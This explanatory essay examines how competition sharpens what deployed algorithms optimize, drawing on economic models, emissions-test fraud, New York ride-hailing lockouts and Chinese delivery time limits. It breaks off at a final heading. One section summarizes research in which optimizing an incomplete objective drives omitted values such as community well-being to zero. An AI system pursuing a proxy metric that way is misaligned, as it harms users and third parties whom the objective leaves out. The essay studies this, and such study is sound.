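# How Market Competition Changes What Deployed AI Systems Optimize, and Who Bears the Cost

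## How a rival changes what a deployed system is set to maximize

Companies let algorithms and AI models make more and more decisions about their customers, such as a driver's route, the order of posts in a feed, the price of a hotel room, or the wording of a chatbot's answer. The company first chooses a quantity for the software to maximize, such as time spent in the app or profit per sale. It usually has rivals, and economists mostly praise this competition because it tends to bring customers lower prices and better products. But a company that fears losing customers may also pursue its target harder than it would without rivals, and some of the harm may fall on people who neither bought nor sold anything. Markets vary a good deal in how often this happens and in how much of the harm a company without rivals would have done anyway.

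The company behind a navigation app, for example, is its *deployer*, which means it provides the algorithm to customers and chooses what the algorithm should achieve. Drivers want a good trip, one that is quick, calm and safe. The company can't log calm but can easily log minutes, so it has the software look for the route that saves the most time. Minutes saved is then the system's *objective*, the quantity the company tunes it to increase. It is also a *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for a good trip.

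*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system pursues its objective at the expense of everything the objective leaves out. Under light pressure, the app sends cars down a residential street when an accident blocks the main road. Under heavy pressure, it sends them down that street and past a school every weekday morning to save twenty seconds. The families who live there suffer the noise and danger, though they are not the app's customers. This harm is a *third-party cost*, which economists call a negative externality.

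All of this could happen with only one navigation app. A company without competitors would still want people to open its app, and saving them minutes is a good way to encourage that. Attributing the cars outside the school to competition therefore requires a *comparison case*, which would be the same street with no rival app or a weaker one.

### What the company does differently

Suppose a second app appears, and drivers can switch to it easily and for free. The company can respond by changing the weights in its formula. If the score for a route was minutes saved minus a penalty for each turn into a residential street, halving the penalty will win over some impatient drivers. The company can also keep the formula and search harder for higher scores, with more experiments and more engineers trying to save seconds. The formula is then no worse than before, but a better search finds more of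 the odd cases where a high-scoring route makes for a bad trip. The company can also drop whatever slows the work down, such as the month-long trial in one city or the rule that someone reads residents' complaints before a new version goes out everywhere. An outsider who inspected only the formula would notice only the changed weights.

Managers may see drivers leaving and cut the penalty on purpose, but apps can also come to push harder without anyone deciding that they should. Managers may copy a rival's feature just because the rival has it, without knowing whether it works. Or every company may keep its settings, and those that happened to start with small penalties keep their users while the others close. The average app then becomes more aggressive although no single app has changed. Internal documents can reveal a deliberate choice, the timing of launches shows imitation, and the record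 of which companies enter and exit shows selection by survival. A law that punishes bad intentions would do little to prevent that selection.

### Two firms and one measured feature

A small model makes the deliberate version exact. Two firms divide a market of fixed size. Each chooses an effort *a* on a feature that customers can compare, which might be minutes saved on a route or minutes cut from a food platform's delivery limit. A firm's share of the market is

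1/2 + *s* × (own *a* − rival's *a*),

where *s* stands for how readily customers compare the two and switch. The firm's *margin*, what it keeps from one more sale after the costs of that sale, is *m*. Effort costs it *a*²/2. With the size of the market set to one, its profit is

*m* × [1/2 + *s* × (own *a* − rival's *a*)] − *a*²/2.

One more unit of effort brings in *ms* and costs *a*, so the firm raises its effort until *a* = *ms*. This is its best choice whatever its rival does, so both firms choose it and each gets half the market.

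If *m* is 20 and *s* is 0.05, both firms choose an effort of 1 and each earns 20/2 − 1/2 = 9.5. If customers begin to compare more readily and *s* rises to 0.15, both choose 3 and each earns 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. Their market shares are unchanged, but each firm earns 4 less because of the extra effort.

Both firms would rather have stayed at 1, but neither can afford to. At the higher *s*, a firm that goes to 3 while its rival stays at 1 takes 80 percent of the market and earns 11.5, while the rival earns 3.5. Competition could push the market toward 3 even if managers never made this calculation. If each firm also had fixed overheads of 5, the one that stayed at 1 would lose money and close.

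To judge the result for everyone, suppose that for each unit of *a*, users gain *v* and third parties lose 2. The two firms together spend *a*² on effort, so total surplus is *va* − 2*a* − *a*², leaving out amounts that do not change with effort. The table includes an additional case in which rivalry also lowers the margin to 6.

| | Effort *a* | Each firm's profit | Third parties' loss | Total surplus, *v* = 8 | Total surplus, *v* = 4 |
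|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.05, *m* = 20 | 1 | 9.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| *s* = 0.15, *m* = 20 | 3 | 5.5 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| *s* = 0.15, *m* = 6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Sharper comparison raises total surplus from 5 to 9 when users value the feature highly, but lowers it from 1 to −3 when they value it half as much. The effort that maximizes surplus is (*v* − 2)/2, which is 3 in the first market and 1 in the second, so the same effort of 3 is optimal in the first and three times too high in the second. The firms have no reason to notice the difference, because *v* affects their choice only through *s* and the loss of 2 doesn't affect it at all. Sharper comparison triples third parties' losses in both markets, including the one where total surplus rises.

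Theory alone cannot settle whether competition raises or lowers effort, as the bottom row of the table shows. Competition often cuts prices, and a customer who brings in less money is worth less effort to win. With *s* at 0.15, effort falls below its starting level of 1 when the margin is below about 6.7. By the same logic, firms whose pricing software keeps prices up through tacit collusion (high prices without any agreement between the sellers) may compete harder on speed or screen time, because each customer they win is worth more.

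In a market of fixed size, a single owner of both firms would choose no effort, since effort would only move customers from one firm to the other. But real services also attract people who would otherwise use nothing. If each unit of a firm's effort brings in *g* such newcomers, competing firms choose *m*(*s* + *g*) and a single owner chooses *mg*. With *m* = 20, *s* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.05, the rivals choose 4 and the single owner chooses 1. In this example, a quarter of the effort and of the harm to third parties would exist without competition. Researchers studying real markets have to estimate this share, and they rarely have the data to do it cleanly.

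### When the measured task crowds out the others

In the two-firm model, a firm simply buys more effort, but extra effort on one task often means less on others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of this problem, for an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) with several duties. Its running example is paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing from their lessons in favor of whatever the test covers.

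In the model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the employer, who sees only noisy signals of some of them, sets a pay rate for each signal. The worker then does whatever pays best. Given that response, the best rates maximize the benefit of the work minus the worker's cost of effort and a charge for the risk from noisy pay. If the worker's cost depends only on total attention, a higher rate for one task pulls attention away from the rest. Rewarding one activity therefore becomes less worthwhile as the activities competing with it for attention become harder to measure, and a flat wage can be better than any bonus even when good measures of output exist.

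Holmstrom and Milgrom also pointed out that an employer can use a second instrument, restricting what else the worker does, and that such restrictions matter most where performance is hard to assess. The navigation company's reviews and trial periods are restrictions of this sort. When a company drops them to keep up with a competitor, it gives up the tool suited to what it cannot measure.

That analysis has no rival employer, so an employer who understands it can choose weak bonuses. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) asked whether an employer can still do this when other firms want the same workers. Their workers have one task that is easy to measure, such as sales or trading profits, and one that is not, such as managing risk or helping colleagues. Competition raises fixed salaries and leaves the balance between tasks alone if firms can see who is talented, but otherwise performance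 pay becomes a way to attract talented workers, because they gain most from it. Each firm then raises its bonuses to attract or keep them, and under perfect competition bonuses always end up above the level that is best for society.

A single employer errs in the other direction, setting incentives too low so that it can keep more of what its best workers produce. As competition increases from zero, welfare therefore rises and then falls. Bénabou and Tirole open with testimony by Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, about Wall Street before the financial crisis: "Well, this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". Weill was worried about losing staff, and the model is also about competition for staff. Applying it to competition for customers is an analogy, but a fairly close one, because a chatbot company cannot see in advance which users will stay for years and may also favor features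 that show up quickly in a comparison. The analogy is also limited because, in the model, competition helps or has no effect when workers differ in their ethics but have equal skill.

In AI systems, the neglected tasks correspond to terms missing from the objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) drew on contract economics to argue that the objectives designers give machines, like contracts, leave things out because writing everything down is impossible or too expensive. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) modeled what happens when a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions fewer than *L* of them. Resources in the model are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

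Their example is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and a limit on users' attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money, and community well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Optimization first moves all four toward 5, and the total climbs to 20. Revenue and engagement quality can still increase, so optimization continues until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

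Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this pattern is general under two conditions. First, states of the world that are extreme enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to what it uses up. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually leaves the person worse off, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine optimizes it. The loss is unlimited if the omitted attribute can fall without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among the arguments for limiting how much optimization power a system has.

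Competition plays no part in the proof, but it can move a company further along the curve. The early stretch of the curve is good for everyone, so a little more pressure on a complacent monopolist may be welcome. One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. This works only if the machine does not change the world faster than people can react, and a company that releases new versions faster to match a competitor gives them less time to do so. In the proof, the person who sets the objective cares about the omitted attributes and will want to fix the omission on noticing it. Outsiders are in a worse position, because a company whose omission hurts only its neighbors may notice and leave it alone.

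Some economists doubt that rivalry wears down standards in this way. Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The morality of markets*, derived an "irrelevance result" in which intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do, though it may still lower the standards of unusually ethical suppliers and of not-for-profits. In their setting, customers can see the costly good deed, and some will pay more for it. Ponthière and Stevens (2025), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, replied that markets pass on moral values imperfectly and so produce too little moral action. For the navigation app, the answer depends on whether drivers know which streets their route avoided, which most have no way to find out, and whether they would accept a slower trip to spare those streets.

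### Hospitals and vehicle emissions tests

In the 1990s, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service competed for contracts, mainly on price, which provided something close to a test of the crowding-out idea. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, compared areas and years with more and less competition. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell, but deaths after heart attacks, which buyers at the time had little means of tracking, rose. In hospital markets where the payer fixes the price, however, competition has generally been associated with better results. This suggests that the rise in deaths came partly from letting hospitals bargain over price when buyers could see little else.

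A fixed price pushes firms to compete on whatever else the customer wants, which is sometimes something harmful. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private repair shops, dealers and gas stations to do them. It fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Service and repairs on a single older car can bring in over $2,000 a year, and an owner whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. In the two-firm model, a nearby competitor raises *s*, and the state's price rule removes the easiest way for *m* to fall.

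Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used the records of 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 to check whether cars passed more often at stations with more rivals nearby. Stations had an average of 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.089 points higher after adjusting for mileage, age, make and model, year and neighborhood. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, 0.07 points amounts to about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

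Stations that are close together could differ from isolated ones in other ways; for example, their mechanics might share tricks. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that serve only the fleets of organizations such as police departments, universities and utilities. These stations can't lose customers to their neighbors, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbors.

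A quirk in the rules allows a further check. A mechanic can clear a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets a set of indicators that come back only after enough driving. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 may take the test with two of these indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one, so the trick is much easier on the older cars. Among the older cars, each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.254 points. The effect was close to zero for newer cars and for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations. Vehicle quality alone is unlikely to explain this pattern.

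New stations reacted most to competition. Those with no competitor nearby had a slightly lower pass rate than established stations, but each nearby rival raised new stations' pass rates by 0.22 percentage points more than it raised those of established stations. New stations were also most at risk of closing. 40 percent closed within a year, and another 34 percent closed the year after. They seem to have chosen to pass more cars because they were at risk of closing. With so many closures, strict stations may also have closed more often than lenient ones, but the stronger reaction among new stations is not by itself evidence of this.

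Bennett and colleagues estimated that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. The owners of those cars got the passing results they wanted, while the people who breathe the exhaust bore the harm. The researchers estimated that the added pollution was equivalent to that of a million extra cars, assuming that each wrongly passed car pollutes twenty times as much as an average one. That factor describes the worst 1 percent of cars, whereas about 7 percent fail, so the pollution estimate is probably too high. But the first competitor seems to have about three times the effect of the average one, which would raise the estimated number of wrongful passes.

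The 39,000 tests are also about 2 percent of all the failures in the data. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of the older tailpipe test, which estimated that stations fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. The tests differ, and stations surely compete over more than two blocks. Even so, most of the cheating does not seem to depend on having a rival that close. Bennett and colleagues add that they cannot establish cause for certain, because owners choose where to open a station and their reasons may also affect pass rates.

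Carmakers have been caught cheating in similar ways. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers who modeled on-road emissions found more cheating where competition was fiercer, measured by a maker's market share and the number of close substitutes for each car. But three German carmakers also polluted more by agreeing, through meetings and emails, to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that neutralizes nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left buyers more trunk space, and the agreement meant none of the three had to worry about another offering a cleaner car.

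## Ride-hailing in New York: idle cars and drivers locked out

Uber and Lyft dominate ride-hailing in New York City, and Uber handles about three quarters of the trips. Each company uses software to match riders with drivers and to set fares and driver pay. The software optimizes for short waits, completed trips and revenue. These tend to go together because a rider facing a long wait may cancel or open the other app. Roughly, the software sends each request to the nearest idle driver. It also raises fares where requests outnumber cars, and raises pay to draw drivers there.

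Waits are short only if idle drivers are already nearby when requests come in. In most cities a driver earns nothing between trips, so the company does not pay for the idle time that keeps riders happy. Idle cars also take up street space and slow everyone else down, at no cost to the company. A single ride-hailing company would have the same reasons to keep cars idle, but two companies need more idle cars than one, even if neither makes its software optimize any harder. If an Uber driver is parked outside a Lyft rider's door, Lyft still has to send its own driver from several blocks away, who drives there empty while the Uber driver keeps waiting.

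### The extra cars a second company needs

Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, estimated how many extra cars this takes. The group, based mostly at MIT and its research center in Singapore, simulated 21 days of taxi trips in each of five cities and looked for the smallest fleet that could reach 95 percent of passengers within five minutes. The results fit a straight line,

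fleet = *A* × trips + *B*,

where *A* × trips is the number of busy cars and *B* is the reserve of idle cars that keeps one close to every possible passenger. Two companies that split the trips need the same number of busy cars between them, but each needs its own reserve, so *B* doubles.

A second company adds 2.5 percent to the total fleet in Manhattan, 8.5 percent in Singapore and 67 percent in Curitiba, a Brazilian city where trips are much sparser and the reserve is therefore a larger part of the fleet. Small companies need the most extra cars relative to their size. If three companies in Singapore had 50, 35 and 15 percent of the trips, the largest would need 8.5 percent more cars than its share of a single fleet, and the smallest would need 48 percent more.

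Kondor and colleagues' simulations hold the number of trips fixed, so lower fares can't attract new riders. They also assume that each passenger uses only one app and never checks the other for a closer car. The researchers counted cars rather than miles driven, so their percentages are not estimates of extra traffic.

### Merging the companies, or only their drivers

*Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (2025), by the economist Nicola Rosaia, models how fares, trips and drivers' hours all respond to competition. The data cover two New York platforms from mid-May to mid-July 2019. According to Rosaia's June 2024 draft, software imitating riders' phones at a grid of points requested quotes from both apps every few seconds. Each reply contained a fare, an expected wait and the positions of the eight nearest idle cars. Rosaia combined these replies with the city's trip records to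 track idle drivers across an area with about 75 percent of the city's ride-hailing trips.

In an average square kilometer, 42 drivers were at work: 22 with a passenger, 5 on the way to one and 15 idle. Drivers could have cut their idle time by *multi-homing*, or keeping both apps open while they waited. Half of all drivers worked for both companies in a given month, but usually for one at a time. Rosaia found matching paths on the two platforms for only 4.5 percent of idle drivers, and some of those matches were probably two different drivers close together.

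Rosaia used a structural model, a set of equations for how people and companies behave, which a researcher fits to data and then solves again under conditions nobody has observed. In this model, riders weigh each app's fare and wait, drivers decide when, where and for which company to work, and each company sets its fares and driver pay in response to the other's. Rosaia estimated how much riders value their time from how they shifted between apps as the gaps in fares and waits changed from hour to hour. Waits fall by about 0.67 percent for each 1 percent more idle cars nearby. At that rate, riders on an app with half the idle cars wait nearly 60 percent longer than they would if one app had them all.

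The model also includes an estimate of each company's objective. Each company maximizes

profit + (1 − *λ*) × rider surplus,

where rider surplus is the value that riders get from their trips beyond what they pay. A company with a *λ* of 1 cares only about profit, and one with a *λ* of 0 counts riders' gains as fully as its own. The values that best fit the actual fares are 0.22 for the larger platform and 0.31 for the smaller. Both companies were charging less than the fares that would maximize immediate profit, perhaps to win users for the long run or to avoid trouble with regulators.

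Rosaia found that the existing market loses $176 million a year in welfare and wastes 21 percent of the traffic that drivers generate. Part of this comes from market power, which lets both companies charge more than a trip costs them. The rest comes from fragmentation, the splitting of riders and drivers between networks that don't share cars. Having two companies causes only the fragmentation, because a single company would have more market power.

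To separate the effect of fares from that of fragmentation, Rosaia modeled an imaginary planner who first set the best fares while the networks stayed apart, and then pooled their drivers as well. In the 2024 draft, which put the total welfare loss at $173 million, better fares recovered $53 million and pooling another $120 million. If the planner instead aimed to reduce traffic without lowering welfare, better fares could cut it by 9 percent and pooling by another 15 percent. Fragmentation therefore accounts for between 60 and 70 percent of both the welfare loss and the avoidable traffic. Welfare here means rider surplus plus the companies' profits, with drivers' gains held constant. It excludes delays to buses, cyclists and other motorists, so only the traffic figures reflect the cost to third parties.

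A merger would put all drivers in one network but end competition over fares. In the published simulation, it cuts driver-generated traffic by 8 percent, raises fares by 4 percent and costs riders $77 million a year. Most of the traffic that disappears is empty cars. In the 2024 draft, a merger cuts traffic by 10 percent but the number of trips by less than 2 percent. Efficiency improves most in outlying areas, because the nearest driver there is often far away and on the other app. In southern Manhattan, where a car is always nearby, the main change is higher fares.

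Whether a merger raises total welfare depends on how far the merged company stops short of maximizing profit. In the draft, welfare rises by $72 million a year if the company shows the same restraint as the larger platform did in 2019, but can fall by as much as $295 million if it maximizes profit.

Riders do better if both companies survive and each can send requests to any idle driver. Traffic then falls by 6 percent and riders gain $63 million a year, according to the published version. *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result in theory. It studies services such as Baidu Map in China, which offers rides from several companies in one app. If the service sends each request to the nearest driver from any company, ridership and welfare rise while the companies still compete on fares. But the companies' profits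 may not rise if there are many companies or plenty of cars.

In New York, the platforms made such sharing harder. Rosaia reports that drivers often received requests only if the app was open on the main screen, so using both apps took two phones or a third-party program. Drivers also had to accept at least 85 percent of requests to keep a status that brought important benefits. The head of Mystro, which sells a program for using several apps, told Rosaia that the platforms "actively put barriers to prevent other apps from accessing their network". Mystro has a commercial interest in making this claim. A company without a rival would have little reason to create such barriers. The smaller company would probably gain most from sharing because it would get access to the larger pool of drivers, so the larger one has a reason to refuse even if sharing would raise their combined profits.

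### Congestion and road deaths

Most research on traffic examines the broader effects of ride-hailing's arrival. *The Cost of Convenience* links its arrival in US cities to about 3 percent more road deaths, among both pedestrians and people in cars. Driving on main roads, fuel use and traffic delays also increased. These effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transit and carpools.

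Evidence from Vancouver is less worrying. British Columbia used an existing regulation to ban ride-hailing from the city in 2013, and *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) uses that ban to study ride-hailing's long-run effects. The paper's initial estimates changed depending on which cities were used for comparison. It then compares Vancouver with a synthetic Vancouver, a weighted mix of other places, and finds no statistically significant effect on transit use, congestion or traffic deaths.

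Neither study compares two companies with one. A single ride-hailing company would also have put more cars on the road and drawn people away from buses, so even if the 3 percent figure is right, it doesn't show how many deaths are due to competition between companies. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, lists ride-hailing's effects on third parties among the unresolved policy questions, and expects these questions to become more urgent as autonomous vehicles make trips cheaper.

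### How the pay formula led to lockouts

Since February 2019, New York City has required ride-hailing companies to pay drivers a minimum for each trip that also covers their waiting time, so idle drivers cost the companies money. The formula adds an amount for the trip's miles to an amount for its minutes, then divides the sum by the *utilization rate*, the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger.

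In an example from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers are logged in for a total of 2 million hours and carry passengers for 1 million of them, so the utilization rate is 50 percent. A trip worth $20 at the basic rates then pays $20 ÷ 0.5 = $40. The commission wanted companies to keep drivers busier, above all by not signing up new ones when there was too little work.

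But the rate covers the whole industry, so neither company pays the full cost of its own idle drivers. Suppose one company signs up more drivers, adding 100,000 idle hours but no trips. The rate falls to 1 ÷ 2.1, or 47.6 percent, and the same trip now costs $42, whichever company provides it. If the million hours with passengers consist of two million half-hour trips, the extra bill is $4 million. If the company that signed up the drivers has a quarter of the trips, it pays $1 million and gets the shorter waits, while its rival pays the other $3 million. A company with no rival would pay the whole $4 million. In the two-firm model, this would amount to a company charging its rival for part of its own effort.

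The rule in force until 2025 also contained a utilization threshold. If actual utilization was at least 53 percent in one calendar year, the city divided by 58 percent when calculating minimum pay in the next. If it was lower, the city divided by the actual figure. A drop from 53 to 52.9 percent would therefore have raised minimum pay by nearly 10 percent from the following March. Between May 2023 and April 2024, actual utilization was 53.3 percent, so the companies were only 0.3 percentage points above the threshold.

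The commission found that the companies kept signing up drivers for years, though stopping could have kept existing drivers busier. Shared rides could have done the same, but the companies made little use of them, and the number of these trips fell by about 95 percent after the pay rule began. To raise utilization, the companies instead locked out drivers who were already at work. A locked-out driver can't log in to receive requests, sometimes in the middle of a shift, and the hours spent waiting to get back in don't count in the formula. In the commission's example, removing 100,000 idle hours raises the utilization rate to 52.6 percent and cuts the payment for the trip from $40 to $38.

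Uber and Lyft first locked drivers out of their apps in 2019. In 2024 Uber started again and Lyft followed. Uber had three quarters of the trips and so stood to keep most of any savings, which may be why it started first. Lyft's response fits what the commission called a "race to the bottom". Drivers locked out of one app log in to the other, which then has too many idle drivers and locks some out as well.

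A single company under the same formula would have kept all the savings from a lockout, so it would have had at least as much reason to lock drivers out. But it would also have paid for every idle hour it created, which would have given it more reason to stop hiring. Competition therefore explains the surplus of drivers and the spread of lockouts from one app to the other better than it explains the lockouts themselves. Drivers bore the cost, as many had bought or rented a car for the job and then lost part of the day's income they were counting on.

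### The 2025 rule and the companies' objections

The city's 2025 rule limits lockouts directly. A company must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to them for at least 16 hours, long enough to work the morning rush, take a break and return for the evening. There are exceptions for misconduct, missing licenses and refusing too many trips. Companies face a $500 fine for each violation.

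The rule also removes much of the reward for a lockout. The city now divides the per-minute part of the payment by 53.3 percent and the per-mile part by 68.5 percent, the estimated share of miles that drivers cover with a passenger. The commission can change these figures only by making a new rule, so lockouts no longer automatically lower the next year's pay. Hiring too many drivers no longer automatically raises it either, so unless the commission steps in, the formula puts less pressure on companies to limit hiring than it once did.

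Under the new rates, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes pays at least $29.07, about 5 percent more than in 2024. The increase comes from higher estimates of drivers' expenses and from inflation. The effects of the two new utilization figures nearly cancel out for a trip like this, since dividing everything by the old 58 percent would have given about $29.15.

Uber and Lyft objected that the city was interfering with their business by limiting their control over who can log in. Uber added that 16 hours of access would conflict with safety rules that limit drivers to 12 hours of trips a day. The commission replied that companies may still cut off drivers who reach that limit. Both companies also disputed the commission's estimate of drivers' expenses, which relied partly on a survey with a usable response rate of 4.8 percent. The commission conceded that old cars keep some resale value and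 lowered its proposed rate from 87.1 to 85 cents per mile.

Lyft warned that higher pay and falling demand would leave the city with too many drivers, force the company to raise fares, and reduce drivers' total income. The commission answered that the companies had made similar predictions for almost seven years without enough evidence. A rough calculation suggests that Lyft's fear is exaggerated. Earlier studies, which Rosaia used to set up the model, imply that if both companies raise fares by 10 percent, they lose about 6 percent of their trips. Driver pay was about 65 percent of the fare in 2019, so passing on a 5 percent raise would increase fares by about 3 percent and reduce trips by about 2 percent. Drivers' total income would then rise by about 3 percent.

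Lyft had also said that it might have to remove drivers from its platform, and permanent removals have since become a separate dispute. *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the two companies sued the city in June 2026 over a new law that they said would force them to keep dangerous drivers. The law bans them from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. A federal district court blocked it, and unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block, according to *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* (Law360). City Hall still sides with the drivers, and in November 2026 the mayor nominated three worker advocates, according to *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

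### Does rivalry raise drivers' pay?

Companies that need drivers have a reason to outbid each other. Lyft may have been doing so in February 2024, when it began guaranteeing drivers a minimum share of what riders pay. But higher pay per trip also attracts more drivers, so drivers wait longer between trips. If joining is easy enough, hourly earnings fall back toward what drivers could make elsewhere.

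Rosaia estimates that New York drivers earned about $15 an hour after car expenses in 2019, the same as the city's minimum wage. The two platforms paid drivers almost the same amount per trip, about $12.50. This similarity may reflect the city's minimum-pay rule, which applied to both companies and took effect three months before the data begin, rather than competition for drivers.

Rosaia's model can't settle the matter, because it assumes that new drivers keep joining until driving is no more attractive than other work. In the model, pay per trip falls by 3.6 percent after a merger. The drop seems to come from pooling drivers rather than from the loss of competition for them, because pay per trip falls by 3.8 percent when the two companies share drivers but remain rivals. Pooling gives each driver more trips per hour, which lets the companies pay less for each trip.

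Working for both companies at once may not raise drivers' pay either. Zhou and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Bernstein and co-authors in which a single driver can earn more by using two apps, but no driver gains if all drivers do.

Regulation has had a more visible effect on pay per trip. The city's minimum for a 7.5-mile trip rose by 26 percent between 2019 and 2025, largely to keep up with inflation and the cost of running a car. But when the minimum makes driving more attractive than other work, it also draws in more people than there are trips for. The commission had expected the companies to limit the number of drivers by signing up fewer of them, but the companies used lockouts instead, so the shortage of work fell on people who had already paid for a car.

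## Food delivery in China: shorter time limits and a subsidy war

Food delivery riders in China work against a time limit that an app sets for each order. In the late 2010s, two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, handled most of these orders. Both shortened the limits, and riders broke traffic laws to keep up. In 2025, the online retailer JD.com entered the market, Ele.me's owner Alibaba began spending heavily to expand, and competition shifted from speed to discounts. The shift to discounts is easier to attribute to competition than the shorter time limits are, and it helped riders more, at least at first.

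### Three kilometers in 38 minutes

The fullest account of the earlier period is *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, which the state-owned magazine Renwu published in September 2020 after six months of reporting. Chuang (2020) translated it into English. The reporters interviewed about 30 riders, as well as station managers, traffic police and sociologists. One former Meituan station manager recalled that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

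These figures come from one man's memory, but riders noticed similar cuts. An Ele.me rider in Beijing saw the shortest limit for a two-kilometer delivery drop from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. Around the same time, a Meituan rider in Chongqing saw the limit for comparable trips drop from 50 minutes to 35. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

When an order comes in, Meituan's software looks for the closest rider with the most direct route, and it usually gives that rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten stops. Since the rider has to collect each meal before delivering it, there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 sequences. The software picks one, and each order has its own time limit.

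Batching orders saves money, and in 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that better planning let four riders carry what had taken five. But a delay at one stop can make every later order in the batch late. One rider waited so long for an elevator in a Beijing hospital that his next six deliveries were all late. The software allows for elevators and cooking times, but a Meituan algorithm expert said that cooking times were hard to predict even with records of past orders. When the kitchen is slower than predicted, the time limit stays the same and the rider has to make up the lost time on the road.

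Late deliveries cost both riders and stations money. Part-time riders, who could choose their orders, lost half the fee for being a minute late. Full-time riders belonged to a delivery station. One in Hunan said he lost money on every order if his on-time rate fell below 98 percent, and twice as much if it fell below 97 percent. Stations with too many late orders lost part of their own income, and the worst tenth in each region risked elimination at the end of the year. Managers therefore had little reason to be lenient with riders. In heavy rain, the software stopped sending orders to riders who already had 12, but managers could still assign them more by hand.

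### How shortcuts shorten the limit

A rider in suburban Shanghai told Renwu that he rode against traffic on almost every order, saving about five minutes each time. Another Shanghai rider estimated that he would complete only half as many orders a day if he obeyed every traffic law. Records of such trips make a route look faster than it is for a rider who obeys the law, and Renwu counted riders' own data among the pressures on them to speed up.

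The companies refused to discuss their formulas, but a hypothetical rule shows how this could work. Suppose a trip takes 35 minutes if the rider obeys the law and 30 if he rides part of the way against traffic, and the software sets the time limit at the average recorded time plus two minutes. If everyone obeys the law, the limit is 37 minutes. If half the riders take the shortcut, the average falls to 32.5 minutes and the limit to 34.5, so the law-abiding riders are now late. Once they take the shortcut too, the limit falls to 32. Nobody at the company has decided that riders should break the law, but the recorded times now make 32 minutes look like enough for a trip that legally takes 35.

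A company with no competitors could create the same loop, but competition may make it worse by giving companies a reason to promise faster delivery and leave riders less spare time. In the example, when the company allows two spare minutes, law-abiding riders start to be late once more than 40 percent of riders take the shortcut. With one spare minute, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

Sometimes the app itself sent riders against traffic. Meituan's navigation directed one rider in Guizhou the wrong way for nearly two kilometers. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for less than a week found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and estimated her delivery time from the shortest route.

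### Accident figures

According to police data, traffic accidents in Shanghai killed or injured a delivery rider about every two days in the first half of 2017. Shenzhen police recorded 12 such casualties per quarter that year. Chengdu police counted 196 accidents involving riders and 155 casualties in 2018.

These counts cover different cities and periods, and they do not show how the risk per delivery changed. Meituan alone delivered 2.5 billion orders in the third quarter of 2019, and orders were growing so quickly that accidents would have increased even if each trip had been as safe as before. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, told Renwu that shorter time limits were the most important cause of the rise in accidents. Her view is consistent with what riders said, but it is a judgment rather than a measured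 result.

Some of the victims were third parties. In Shanghai in February 2018, an Ele.me rider speeding on a road closed to scooters hit a senior emergency doctor, who died after a month in intensive care. A Meituan rider on his first day at work broke a passerby's leg, and his station had not insured him. The person in charge said the station had asked the rider to make deliveries but had never told him to run into anyone.

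### Was competition to blame?

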